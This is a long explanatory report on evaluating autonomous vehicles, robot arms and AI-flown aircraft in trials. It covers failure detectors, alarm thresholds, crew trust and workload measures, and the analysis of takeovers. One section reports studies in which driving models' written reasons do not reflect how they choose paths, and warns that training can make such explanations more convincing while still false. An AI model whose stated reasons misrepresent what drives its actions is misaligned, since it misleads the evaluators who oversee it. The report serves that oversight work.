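| Hide-and-Seek, by Park and colleagues | Activations | Successes and failures | Balanced accuracy 0.71 to 0.89 on unseen tasks | Balanced accuracy 0.91 and 0.97 on unseen tasks |

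The methods can't be ranked from these figures, because the robots, tasks and thresholds differ. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) ran several detectors on the same simulated tasks. With OpenVLA, an open-source robot model, FIPER had a balanced accuracy of 0.81, and the simpler version of SAFE had 0.69. But FIPER's alarms came later, on average 81 per cent of the way through failed runs, compared with 64 per cent for SAFE. These averages count a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run. With another model, π0, both detectors had a balanced accuracy of about 0.87.

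Liu and colleagues designed ReAP to warn earlier. It predicts how the scene will look after the robot's proposed movements, using visual features that separate success from failure. If the predicted scene resembles a failure, the alarm can sound before the robot moves. With OpenVLA, its alarms came on average 33 per cent of the way through a run, at a balanced accuracy of 0.77. A test team with a safety pilot aboard might prefer these earlier alarms to FIPER's higher accuracy, since a late alarm leaves the pilot little time to take over.

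All of these detectors reduce the network's condition to one or two numbers. An evaluator can use them to see roughly when to look, but not whether the robot misjudged the object's position or chose a bad grip, which a log of separate modules might show. The tests used robot arms and one chair-pushing robot, and Gu and colleagues don't know whether a detector trained on one type of robot would work on another.

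### Setting the alarm threshold

Turning a score into an alarm requires a threshold. Many of these teams use conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from successful runs and limits false alarms without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution.

The simplest version, which Lee and Har use, takes the peak score from each of *n* successful runs. The peak matters because the alarm sounds if the score exceeds the threshold at any moment. Testers choose an acceptable false alarm rate, *a*, and sort the peaks from lowest to highest. The threshold is the peak at this rank, rounded up to a whole number:

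k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉

With 99 successful runs and a limit of 5 per cent, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th-lowest peak. The peak of another successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm on that run is at most 5 per cent.

This 5 per cent is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the testers might have collected. For any one set, the true false alarm rate will usually be somewhere between 2 and 9 per cent. With only 20 successful runs, the number Lee and Har had for their real arm, the threshold is the highest peak, so one unusual run can determine it. With fewer than 19, the rank needed to set the threshold doesn't exist, and testers have to accept a higher false alarm rate or collect more runs.

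SAFE uses a threshold that changes during the run, since its score naturally grows. Functional conformal prediction builds a band around the scores of successful runs so that, with a chosen probability, a new successful run stays below the upper edge throughout. Setting a separate limit for each moment doesn't achieve this, because every moment adds another chance of a false alarm. In Römer and colleagues' tests, which averaged over nominal false alarm rates of 1 to 10 per cent, FIPER flagged 35 per cent of successful runs with separate limits and 16 per cent with a band.

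Even 16 per cent is above the nominal rates, and changed conditions are a likely reason. The guarantee holds only if the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that the order of the runs carries no information. If testers calibrate in dry weather and then drive in rain, the wet runs may have higher scores even when nothing goes wrong. When Gu and colleagues calibrated SAFE on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones, false alarms exceeded the chosen rate on three of five benchmarks.

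One remedy is to include altered conditions in the calibration. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) trained and calibrated a SAFE detector on runs that included distracting objects and reworded instructions. They measured F1, which combines the share of alarms that are genuine with the share of failures caught. On a real arm running π0, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54, averaged over false alarm settings from 10 to 90 per cent. However, flagging every run as a failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half the test runs failed. They acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee, and that changes unlike the ones they tried may still defeat the detector.

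The guarantee does not limit misses, so an alarm that never sounds would satisfy it. In one of Lee and Har's simulated tests, with objects moved from their usual places, an alarm based on how scattered the actions were had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing, even though they had set its threshold by the same rule. Successful runs show how high the score goes in normal operation, but testers need failures to learn how often it stays low despite a problem. They can cause some failures in a simulator, and the crew's reactions may reveal others during a trial.

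As with the mine detector, the probability that an alarm is genuine depends on how common failures are, so a 5 per cent limit does not mean that an alarm is 95 per cent likely to be genuine.

### When the system gives reasons in words

Before choosing a path, some driving models write a sentence such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck". Unlike the network's activations, this sentence is readable, but it is also an output of the network and may not describe how the network chooses the path.

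In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties of a system's reasoning. Reasoning is functional if producing it improves the system's performance, and faithful if it reflects how the system reached its decision. Learning to write reasons could make a model drive better even if those reasons don't explain what it does.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested the faithfulness of four driving models' written reasons. They edited the reasons each model wrote, left the images unchanged, and had the model plan a path from the edited text. One edit replaced a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian with a statement that the way was clear. Others reversed the direction, substituted a decision from a different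 scene, deleted the text, or replaced it with meaningless characters.

Any change of wording might disturb a network slightly, so the researchers also tried a paraphrase and subtracted its effect. They then compared the remaining shift in the path with the shift caused by blanking out the cameras.

For two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or filling it with meaningless characters had about 16 per cent of the effect on the path that blanking the cameras had, while changing the text's meaning had only about 3 per cent. Their paths therefore depended more on having some text than on what it meant. Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 was the most responsive model, and changes of meaning had 14 to 19 per cent of the effect of blanking its cameras.

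A car that responds only weakly to false text in its reasoning may still be driving well. If a pedestrian is plainly visible, the car should stop even when its reasoning includes the sentence "the road is clear". But it then stops because of the image, and an evaluator who thinks the sentence caused the manoeuvre will be wrong.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited reasons matched the planned paths. In every scene where a model's reason specified going left or right, they compared that direction with the side on which its path ended. AutoVLA's path matched the stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched in 71 of 155, and that of an earlier version, Alpamayo-R1, in 59 of 121, which is about what a coin toss would give. The measure may undercount matches when movements are small, because a car that nudges right on a road that bends left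 can still end up on the left. Even so, Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths ended only a centimetre apart sideways at the median.

AutoVLA's stated reasons therefore predict its direction well, although changing their meaning hardly affects its path. This may be because the reasons and the path both depend on the driving instruction that the model also receives. An instruction to turn left could produce both a sentence about turning left and a path to the left. Agreement between the two would then be poor evidence that the model's reasoning led to the turn.

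The researchers also erased the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images and ran the model again. The new text consistently left out the erased object, so the stated reasons depended on the scene. But the new path didn't always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's stated manoeuvre changed from a nudge right to a nudge left while its path stayed almost the same.

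Two other studies give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Foutter and colleagues had a person judge 200 driving samples from Alpamayo before and after training that rewarded better driving. The paths often improved even when the reasons stayed the same or got worse. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which things in a scene affected the car's behaviour. They found no significant correlation between the accuracy of the models' answers and the accuracy of their paths, but with only 13 models, a correlation weaker than about 0.55 would not have reached significance.

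The problem also affects robot arms. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes tests on DeepThinkVLA, a model trained partly to strengthen the link between its reasoning and its actions. Removing the reasoning changed the model's actions in 18.6 per cent of cases, and replacing it with gibberish changed them in 22.2 per cent. The actions therefore depended somewhat on the reasoning, but correcting mistakes in the reasoning did not detectably improve task success.

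Developers can train models to give more consistent reasons. Foutter and colleagues built a critic that checks whether the reasons fit the image, one another and the chosen path, and used its scores as a reward in training. By their measure, the reasons became 4 per cent more faithful than those of a leading method that rewards only agreement between reasons and actions. They also prove that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model can give perfectly consistent reasons while computing the path in some other way, so this training could also produce explanations that are more convincing but still false.

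The safest way to use a model's stated reasons in a trial is to log them and check them against its other outputs. In *Do What You Say*, Wu and colleagues (2025) do this for robot arms by simulating the outcomes of several possible action sequences and comparing them with the model's written plan. Evaluators could similarly flag every moment when a car's path contradicts its stated direction, without access to activations. This check would have flagged 15 of 202 scenes for AutoVLA, few enough to inspect one by one, but 84 of 155 for Alpamayo-1.5, too many to help evaluators find the runs that were going wrong.

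## Measuring the crew's attention, workload and trust

Evaluators can't observe a pilot's trust directly, so they record eye movements, heartbeats and questionnaire answers and infer which state of mind produced them. They also have to interpret a network's activations, because these don't contain a list of objects.

Besides situation awareness, evaluators usually want to know about attention, workload and trust. Attention is what a person is concentrating on, and workload is the mental effort their tasks demand. Trust, as this research usually defines it, is a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) lists all four separately, because a problem with any of them may explain why a person and a machine failed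 to work together. The four don't always change together. A pilot may trust the software but watch it closely because the job requires it, or distrust it but be too busy to look.

### What each instrument records

| Measure | What evaluators record | What they hope to learn | What else could cause the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Where the eyes and head point, and for how long | What the person is attending to | Habit, a bright display, or staring with the mind elsewhere |
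| Heart rate | Beats per minute, and the variation between beats | Workload or stress | Hard turns, heat, caffeine |
| Skin conductance | How easily a small current crosses the skin, which depends on sweat | Arousal | A hot cockpit, excitement |
| Brain activity | Electrical signals at the scalp, or oxygen in the blood near the brain's surface | Mental effort | Head movement, or thoughts about something else |
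| Questionnaire | Ratings, usually after the run | Trust, workload or awareness as the person perceives them | Poor memory, or how the run ended |
| Factual questions | Correct answers, and the time taken to give them | Situation awareness | A lucky guess, or a question that prompted the person to look |

Gaze is the easiest measure to interpret when it shows that a pilot never looked at a line of text, because the pilot can't have read it. A pilot who did look may have been thinking about something else. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, cite a review which found that eye tracking and heart measures can help assess situation awareness, but they consider the evidence too thin for firm recommendations.

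Sensors can record heart rate and skin conductance continuously without interrupting the pilot. But Palmer, Richards and Shelton-Rayner (2022) write in *An Innovative Measure of Cognitive Function in the Human-Autonomy Partnership* that heart measures respond to only a few components of workload, and that skin conductance doesn't show what kind of thinking a task requires. Neither measures trust directly. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) recorded the heart activity and eye movements of US Army aviators but left both out of their analysis of trust, arguing that bodily arousal is closer to stress. In a fighter jet, a raised heart rate may not indicate stress either, since a hard turn raises it even in a pilot who trusts the software completely.

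Brain measures reflect thinking more directly but are harder to use in a moving vehicle. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp, and movement and electrical noise interfere with the recording. Both disturb functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) less. It uses a band on the head that shines infrared light through the skull and measures how much returns. Blood absorbs the light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, and active brain regions receive more oxygenated blood. Researchers can therefore estimate which parts of the brain's surface are working harder, but not what the person is thinking about.

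### Personal baselines

People differ so much that a reading often means little unless it is compared with the same person's resting level. Suppose pilot A's heart rate rises from 55 beats a minute at rest to 80 during a trial, while pilot B's rises from 80 to 85. Pilot B has the higher rate during the trial, but pilot A has reacted far more strongly.

When Palmer and colleagues used fNIRS, readings varied widely among their 32 participants, and the sensors sat over slightly different brain regions on heads of different sizes. So the researchers paired neighbouring sensors and expressed each reading as a change from the participant's resting level.

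Evaluators need a suitable baseline to interpret changes in the crew's measurements. If they compare readings from a dogfight with readings from a parked aircraft, the difference includes the effects of noise, heat and acceleration as well as any reaction to the software. A more useful baseline would be the same manoeuvres with a trusted human pilot at the controls.

Baselines also shift from day to day. Ranes and colleagues excluded anyone who had consumed caffeine in the previous 16 hours, alcohol in the previous 24 hours or nicotine in the previous two hours. Few test teams could impose such rules on a crew for months, but a team could still log what each person consumed and how they slept.

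Trust ratings need a baseline too. Before their experiment, Ranes and colleagues asked the aviators how readily they trusted technology in general. Those who reported trusting it more readily also tended to report more trust in the automation afterwards, so a high rating may reflect the aviator's general trust in technology as much as the system itself.

### Questionnaires and factual questions

A widely used trust questionnaire has twelve statements, some about trust and some about distrust, which people rate from 1 to 7. Pilots can rate their workload on the ten-level Bedford scale. Evaluators use these forms to ask people directly about their trust or workload, and many researchers treat the answers as the standard for judging other measures. But people have to pause or finish the task to fill in the forms, as Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *Estimation of Subjectively Reported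 Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness*.

Asking a pilot to rate their workload during a dogfight diverts their attention from the fight and adds to that workload. If the tester waits until after landing, the pilot has to sum up the whole flight in one number, from memory and knowing how it ended. A favourable overall rating may hide a moment of alarm three minutes in, or a gradual change. Trust, for example, can grow or decline over time, as Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*. As a compromise, Ranes and colleagues had their simulator prompt participants to rate their workload on a slider several times during each five-minute run.

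Questionnaires on situation awareness have a further weakness, because people often don't know what they have missed. The best known, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), combines ratings of how well people understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they had available:

score = understanding − (demand − supply)

If a task gets busier, demand rises and the SART score falls, even if the person understands the situation as well as before. Critics therefore argue that SART largely measures workload. Green and colleagues report that SART scores predict mission performance only weakly, and that one analysis of many studies found no link between the scores and people's answers to factual questions.

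Testers can measure awareness directly by asking factual questions. A tester might ask a pilot where the other aircraft is, whether it is in a position to attack, and where it will be in ten seconds. These questions cover the pilot's perception, understanding and expectation. In one established method, SAGAT, the tester freezes a simulation at a random moment, hides the displays and asks the questions. In another, SPAM, the simulation keeps running while a question waits for the operator to accept it when they have time, and the tester measures how long a correct answer takes. The two methods predict performance about equally well.

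Testers can't freeze a real flight to question the pilot, and asking about another aircraft during the flight may prompt a pilot who had forgotten it to look. Green and colleagues suggest short, separate tests in a simulator or during planned pauses. They warn against assuming that an operator who performed well was aware of the situation, because awareness makes a good result more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

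### The L-29 jet flights

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which began in 2019, used dogfights to develop AI that pilots could trust to fly the aircraft while they managed the wider battle. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that Air Force test pilots flew in two-seat L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their physiological responses for clues to whether they trusted the AI.

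Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations* explains that on the early flights, a safety pilot in the front seat carried out the AI's commands, making it seem to the evaluation pilot in the back that the AI was flying. This let researchers study trust before they had connected any software to the controls. But evaluation pilots may have felt safe because they trusted the safety pilot rather than the AI.

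The programme's main measure was the average time between the pilot's decisions to disengage the AI. Researchers also began to track the pilot's head and eyes, and compared the time spent looking outside to check on the AI with the time spent on the battle task. A pilot who looked outside for 40 seconds of a two-minute fight and spent the other 80 on the battle task would have a ratio of 0.5. A lower ratio on the next flight might mean the pilot trusted the AI more or the battle task had become harder.

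Few results on pilots' trust in live dogfights are public, and the samples are small. In the main study, *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (2022), Highland, Schnell and colleagues had nine pilots each take part in nine dogfight scenarios in the air. They tracked disengagements, how often the pilots checked on the AI, and workload, used traditional questionnaires to validate these measures, and concluded that the measures could indicate trust in real time. But they left it to later work to determine whether the pilots' trust was appropriate, too high or too low, which an evaluator would need to know before deciding whether to rely on a crew's confidence.

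Crew ratings can also depend on the opponent. In *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario*, Lyons, Highland and colleagues (2022) asked six students at the Air Force Test Pilot School to rate how appropriately an AI agent behaved while a human pilot followed its directions. The ratings varied with the difficulty of the adversary, so a rating from one kind of fight may not apply to another. Workload may vary in the same way. In the master's thesis *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, Thompson (2022) set out to separate the effects of the fight, such as the distance between the aircraft, from those of the pilot's tasks and displays.

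In a more recent study, which ACE partly funded, pilots performed combat tasks during live manoeuvres while an AI appeared to fly the aircraft. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, compared flights with and without a system that helped pilots divide their attention. With the system, the pilots performed their tasks better, reported less workload and trusted the AI more. The system didn't do the flying, so trust apparently rose without any improvement in how the aircraft flew.

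### Estimating mental states from actions

Kintz and colleagues at the University of Colorado looked for a way to avoid interrupting people with forms. They had 15 people each complete 12 trials of a little over a minute in a spacecraft simulator. Participants kept a space station in their crosshairs, pressed a button when a side light changed colour, and called out fuel and distance readings. They then chose one of two voltage settings with advice from an autonomous system that was right in nine of the 12 trials.

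The researchers measured trust by how long a participant took to confirm a voltage, workload by how long the side light stayed lit before the participant responded, and situation awareness by the share of readings the participant called out on time. After each trial, participants filled in questionnaires, and the researchers tested how well statistical models could predict the answers.

The researchers tested whether the models would work for new people by leaving out one participant at a time, fitting each model to the other participants' data and predicting the left-out person's answers. For trust and awareness, a score of 0 means a model did no better than guessing the average, and 1 means perfect prediction.

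| Information in the model | Trust | Workload: exact level | Workload: within one level | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one action measure | −0.02 | 24% | 56% | 0.01 |
| Adding details of the task and performance | 0.18 | 27% | 71% | 0.51 |
| Adding the person's background | 0.48 | 37% | 75% | 0.23 |

Actions alone predicted almost nothing about a new person's trust or awareness. For workload, the 75 per cent figure counts predictions within one level of the correct one, a range that can cover three of the scale's ten levels. The weakest model scored 56 per cent on the same measure. The best model predicted the exact level only 37 per cent of the time.

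Background information, which included attitudes to automation, improved the trust predictions considerably but made the awareness predictions worse. The awareness model used reaction time, display experience and handedness, and with only 15 people it probably learned coincidental patterns. Fitting a model to each individual didn't reliably help. When the researchers held out single trials for testing instead of whole people, the trust score fell from 0.55 for the general model with background information to 0.22 for the most personalised one. Twelve short trials may be too few to learn how one person behaves.

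Even a perfect model of this kind would only reproduce the questionnaire scores, and SART's scores mix awareness with workload. Kintz and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their action measures apply only to these tasks. A test team would have to find equivalent measures for its own cockpit and check them against its own crew.

### One reading, several explanations

The driving study by Palmer and colleagues illustrates the main difficulty with all these measures. Participants in a driving simulator took a Stroop test, in which, for example, the word "red" appears in blue letters. They took it once while steering the car and once while the car appeared to drive itself, although they were actually watching a recording of an experimenter's drive.

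Compared with the Stroop test alone, manual driving raised activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex that people use for effortful decisions, while automated driving produced no significant rise there. Participants also made more Stroop errors when they drove manually. Palmer and colleagues conclude that automation reduced mental effort and left more capacity for the other task. However, they compared each drive with the Stroop test rather than with the other drive, so their evidence that the two drives differed is weaker than a direct comparison would provide.

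If a safety driver's prefrontal activity fell in the same way during a road trial, the fall could have at least three explanations. The driver may have learned that the car handles this road well and trusted it for good reason. The driver may just have had less to do, and would have shown the same fall with a worse system. Or the driver may have stopped paying attention. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, partly because participants risked nothing by ignoring a recorded drive.

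Increased activity is also ambiguous. Activity rose in some prefrontal areas when the automated car displayed very little information about its decisions. The researchers first suggest that participants were studying the road to work out what the car was doing, but then favour uncertainty about its decisions as the explanation, because manual driving with the Stroop test had produced a similar pattern. An evaluator might want a safety driver to study the road closely, but would want to know the reason for any uncertainty.

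Combining several measures can help narrow down why a driver's prefrontal activity falls. If the driver keeps watching the road and correctly answers questions about nearby traffic, lost attention is an unlikely cause. A lighter workload and justified trust are harder to tell apart, and evaluators also need to know whether the car was performing well.

Attention can decline because a system performs well. Green and colleagues describe an older experiment in which an operator understood the situation less well under full automation than under partial automation or none. *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (2024) describes a test of two automatic pilots working with human crews. The one that avoided collisions damaged the aircraft less than the one that followed waypoints, but only 44.4 per cent of participants passed a situation-awareness question when using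 it, compared with 70.3 per cent for the other. The paper therefore recommends automation that keeps people engaged enough to take over.

### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual reliability. If software wins 60 of 100 fights of a certain kind, a pilot with calibrated trust expects it to win about 60 per cent of them. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) applies a looser test to pilots who supervise dogfighting software, looking only for errors that would lead the pilot to choose wrongly whether to let the software fly. It compares three probabilities: the software's true chance of success, P(auto); the pilot's estimate of that chance, P(trust); and the pilot's own chance of success when flying manually, P(man).

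- Over-trust: P(trust) > P(man) > P(auto)
- Under-trust: P(trust) < P(man) < P(auto)

Suppose the software wins 60 per cent of fights and the pilot would win 75 per cent. A pilot who believes the software wins 90 per cent over-trusts it and will leave it in control when they should fly. A pilot who believes it wins 70 per cent also overestimates it, but will still correctly choose to fly. The pilot's 75 per cent is the trust threshold here, the level of trust a crew member needs before leaving the system in control in a given situation.

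This test leaves out what the pilot could do with the time saved. Ranes and colleagues gave 17 aviators four simultaneous tasks, any of which they could automate. Each 10 per cent increase in automation use went with a gain of about one point in the overall task score. A pilot might sensibly let slightly inferior software fly the aircraft to free time for managing a battle that would otherwise go unmanaged.

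Calibration also has to hold in each situation, because an average can hide errors. If software succeeds 95 per cent of the time in clear weather and 50 per cent in cloud, and two-thirds of its flying is in clear weather, its average success rate is 80 per cent. A pilot who expects 80 per cent everywhere looks calibrated overall, but trusts the software too little in clear weather and far too much in cloud.

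Evaluators therefore need to know how reliable the system is before they can say whether the crew's trust is calibrated. If they treat high trust as evidence of reliability, they are assuming what the trial was supposed to establish. This was a practical problem for Taylor's prototype pilot display, which was meant to show the software's chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. That figure was hard to calculate and would help only if it was reliable. Taylor also notes that calibrating trust sometimes means telling pilots to trust the system less.

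People may not use a system more when it is more reliable, either. Ranes and colleagues set the automation to be 70 per cent reliable in some runs and 90 per cent in others, and the aviators used it about equally in both. Their trust ratings didn't predict how much they used it. They were more likely to accept the simulator's prompts to switch it on when their workload was high, so heavy use may sometimes mean the crew is overloaded. With 17 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of trust, and the five-minute runs may have been too short for the aviators to notice the difference in reliability.

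Evaluators can learn more by checking whether people rely on the system when it is right and reject its advice when it is wrong. In the Colorado experiment, a gauge gave participants independent evidence, which helped them accept all 135 correct recommendations and reject 35 of the 45 incorrect ones. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have appeared to trust the system more but chosen the wrong voltage 45 times instead of ten.

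## Crew interventions and visible reactions as evidence of error

Testers have to infer trust and workload, but the log clearly records interventions, meaning any crew actions that override or disengage the system. It is harder to work out why the person acted, because people often take over when the system is doing nothing wrong.

### Reasons for taking over

| Reason | Example on the road | What evaluators can check | What it may reveal about the machine |
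|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | The car keeps its speed towards a stopped lorry | Whether the software had planned to brake in time | A fault in perception, prediction or planning |
| Caution | The car would have braked, but later than the driver liked | The planned braking and the gap it would have left | A driving style that alarms people, perhaps without danger |
| Impatience | The car waits at a junction while safe gaps go by | The gaps it turned down | Overcautious planning |
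| Routine | The driver turns off the road, or the test route ends | The route, the indicators and the trial plan | Nothing, or a limit that everyone already knew about |

An evaluator who counts every takeover as a machine error may mostly be counting ordinary driving. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in everyday traffic. The drivers' cars had Level 2 assistance, which controls speed and steering while the driver supervises, much as a safety driver does. Each recording covers the ten seconds before and after the system disengaged and includes road video, the driver's pedal and steering inputs, and the system's status. About 60 per cent of the takeovers accompanied a turn, a lane change or a stop at a light or sign.

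Sorting interventions takes judgement. When members of the research team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the first labels, they agreed with those labels 79 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.53. Those labels describe manoeuvres that are visible on video. Separating cautious interventions from necessary ones is harder still, because the video doesn't show the driver's reason.

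After removing routine manoeuvres and unclear cases, Wang and Zhou had 6,206 takeovers during lane keeping or car following. Drivers braked or steered in most of these, and in 65.6 per cent of the cases where they did, they began before the system disengaged. The median gap was 0.08 seconds, but its size depends partly on each car's rules for handing back control. Pressing the accelerator may override the system without disengaging it, and a driver can disengage it with a button without moving a pedal. A trial therefore needs to log the first human input as well as the change of mode.

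The researchers also reviewed 749 takeovers with small safety margins, abrupt motion or a strong response from the driver. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the vehicle was clearly visible in the video but was missing from the recorded object data, appeared there late, or was inconsistent with it. These look like the best candidates for real perception faults. However, the recorder had no access to which vehicle the factory systems had chosen to follow, so the fault may sometimes have been in the recorder's data rather than the system driving the car.

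### What Vay's safety drivers corrected

Evaluators can learn more about a takeover if the driver was talking before being overruled. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) studied safety drivers at Vay, whose staff drive cars from a distant control station over a video link. The safety drivers were overriding human trainees rather than software, so the difficulties of interpretation apply to autonomous systems but the error rates don't.

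Between August 2023 and December 2024, 25 remote drivers covered 14,292 kilometres in Las Vegas. Hans and Adamy used video to classify 183 interventions. The remote driver failed to respond in time to other road users or obstacles in 69 cases, was leaving the lane in 41, braked too late for a sign or signal in 35, and mishandled a light turning red in 14. The other 24 had various causes.

Remote drivers had to announce what they intended and what they saw. Drivers with less than 200 kilometres of experience accounted for 27 of the late-braking cases. In 25 of these, they had called out the sign or light before failing to brake adequately, and in the other two they were concentrating on other road users. Both kinds of failure would look like late braking to a passenger. The spoken record can be used to tell whether a driver missed the sign or saw it and misjudged the brake pedal, just as a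 log of detected objects and commands could be used for software.

Interventions fell steeply over a trainee's first 400 kilometres and then levelled off. Failures to respond to others led to an intervention every 84 kilometres among drivers with under 200 kilometres of experience, but only every 933 kilometres among those with 500 to 800. Much of this decline is probably due to learning. But only 16 of the 25 trainees contributed driving at the highest level of experience, and if the weaker ones had dropped out, the rate would have fallen even without learning. The safety drivers may also have given familiar trainees more leeway. Similarly, a falling intervention rate in a software trial may mean that the software improved, the routes became easier, or the crew came to trust the software enough to wait longer before intervening.

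Hans and Adamy kept only the interventions in which the safety driver was right to take over because of a remote driver's mistake, leaving out technical failures and the mistakes of other road users. Their 183 cases therefore can't show what proportion of all interventions was justified. An intervention could count as justified even if no crash was coming, since safety drivers also stepped in when a trainee broke a traffic rule or did something other than what they had announced. Hans and Adamy say it remains unclear whether the mistakes would have become dangerous.

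### Replaying a run without the intervention

To estimate whether a takeover prevented harm, evaluators can continue the run in a simulator without it:

1. Restore the scene just before the first human input, with every road user's position and speed and the software's internal state.
2. Let the same version of the software continue, and generate new sensor data as the car departs from its recorded path.
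3. Move the other road users according to some assumption about their behaviour.
4. Record any collision and the smallest gap, then repeat with small changes to timing, sensor noise and the behaviour of others.

The answer can depend on step 3. Suppose a test car travelling at 20 metres per second is 30 metres behind a car travelling at 10, and the safety driver brakes. In the replay, the software waits another second and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. If the car ahead holds its speed, the gap shrinks to 7.5 metres and nobody is hurt, so the takeover was merely cautious. If the car ahead brakes to a stop at 2 metres per second squared, it stops 55 metres from where the test car began, but the test car needs 70 metres to stop, so the takeover prevented a crash.

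The simplest assumption in a replay is that everyone else moves as they did in the recording. That is often reasonable for a vehicle ahead, whose driver may pay little attention to the car behind. It is a poor assumption for a following driver who braked because the safety driver braked. In the replay, that vehicle would slow down even if the software had not yet braked, so the simulator would underestimate the danger of a rear collision if the software braked later and harder. Similarly, a pedestrian who crossed because the car had stopped would walk into the car's path in the replay if the software did not stop.

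Evaluators can instead extrapolate the other road users' motion from the moment of takeover, or simulate them with models that respond to the test car. Extrapolation ignores any later change in their behaviour. Responsive models allow for such changes, but if they are too good at avoiding collisions, they will prevent some that the software's mistakes would have caused. Evaluators can at least run the replay under several assumptions to see whether the result depends on them.

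Wang and Zhou measured how much guessing the other vehicle's motion can add to the error in a simulation. They fitted a model of human braking to 822 takeovers in which the car kept following the same vehicle, then simulated five seconds of driving for people whose data they hadn't used in the fitting. The median error in the gap was 1.34 metres when they supplied the recorded motion of the vehicle ahead, and 1.84 metres when they extrapolated it. If a replay ends with a gap of only a metre, evaluators therefore can't tell whether the vehicles would have collided. These errors were also measured in ordinary following after a takeover, and evaluators have no recording to check a simulation of a run that never took place.

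The researchers used the same model to compare the assistance system with a human driver. For each moment of an approach, they simulated how a typical human, starting one second earlier, would have responded to the recorded motion of the vehicle ahead. They compared looming (the closing speed divided by the gap) in the real and simulated approaches. Across 1,887 approaches, 308 of which ended in disengagement, the odds of disengagement in the next quarter-second were about 20 per cent higher for each 0.01 per second by which real looming exceeded the simulated human level.

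This is some evidence that drivers take over when a car approaches more aggressively than a person would, but it doesn't show that those approaches would have ended badly. Wang and Zhou say their recordings can't establish what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on. The measure also added little to predictions based on the current approach, raising the ROC-AUC from 0.756 to 0.765.

It is tempting to skip the simulation and judge the takeover by how close the car came to a collision afterwards. The usual measure is time to collision, the gap *s* divided by the closing speed *c*. Among 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead, 78.5 per cent had a lower minimum in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. That doesn't mean the drivers made things worse. With *b* as the rate at which braking reduces the closing speed, time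 to collision changes at the rate

−1 + s·b / c²

The time to collision starts to rise only when *b* exceeds c²/s. Half that braking is enough to avoid a collision if the driver starts at once and keeps it up. In the example above, with the car ahead holding its speed, the thresholds are 3.3 and 1.7 metres per second squared. A safety driver who brakes at 2.5 avoids the car ahead by 10 metres, but the time to collision first dips from 3 seconds to about 2.8. The time to collision can therefore be short after a takeover even when the driver is already braking hard enough to avoid a collision.

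### Faces, voices and posture

A crew member may wince, swear or lean forward without touching the controls. If evaluators could detect such reactions reliably, they would have evidence of errors that never led to a takeover. Researchers have been testing this idea through ERR@HRI, a series of public challenges in which teams try to detect robot errors from recordings of people.

In the first *ERR@HRI* challenge, held in 2024, people talked to a robot that coached them on well-being. The challenge had separate categories for robot mistakes and for awkwardness that users showed when the robot had made no mistake. Evaluators of a vehicle would also need the second category, for example when a passenger is tense because the road is narrow.

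Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025), in *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, distinguish errors by whose expectations the robot failed to meet. They used nearly 16 hours of conversation from 101 sessions, in which 42 users talked to a social robot or a voice assistant about tasks such as planning a trip. An error from the system's perspective was a noticeable departure from how the designers meant the robot to behave, such as interrupting the user or failing to reply, while an error from the user's perspective was behavior that didn't match what the user expected. Coders can't see expectations, so they identified user-perspective errors by marking when a user disruptively interrupted the robot, in words or otherwise, to correct it.

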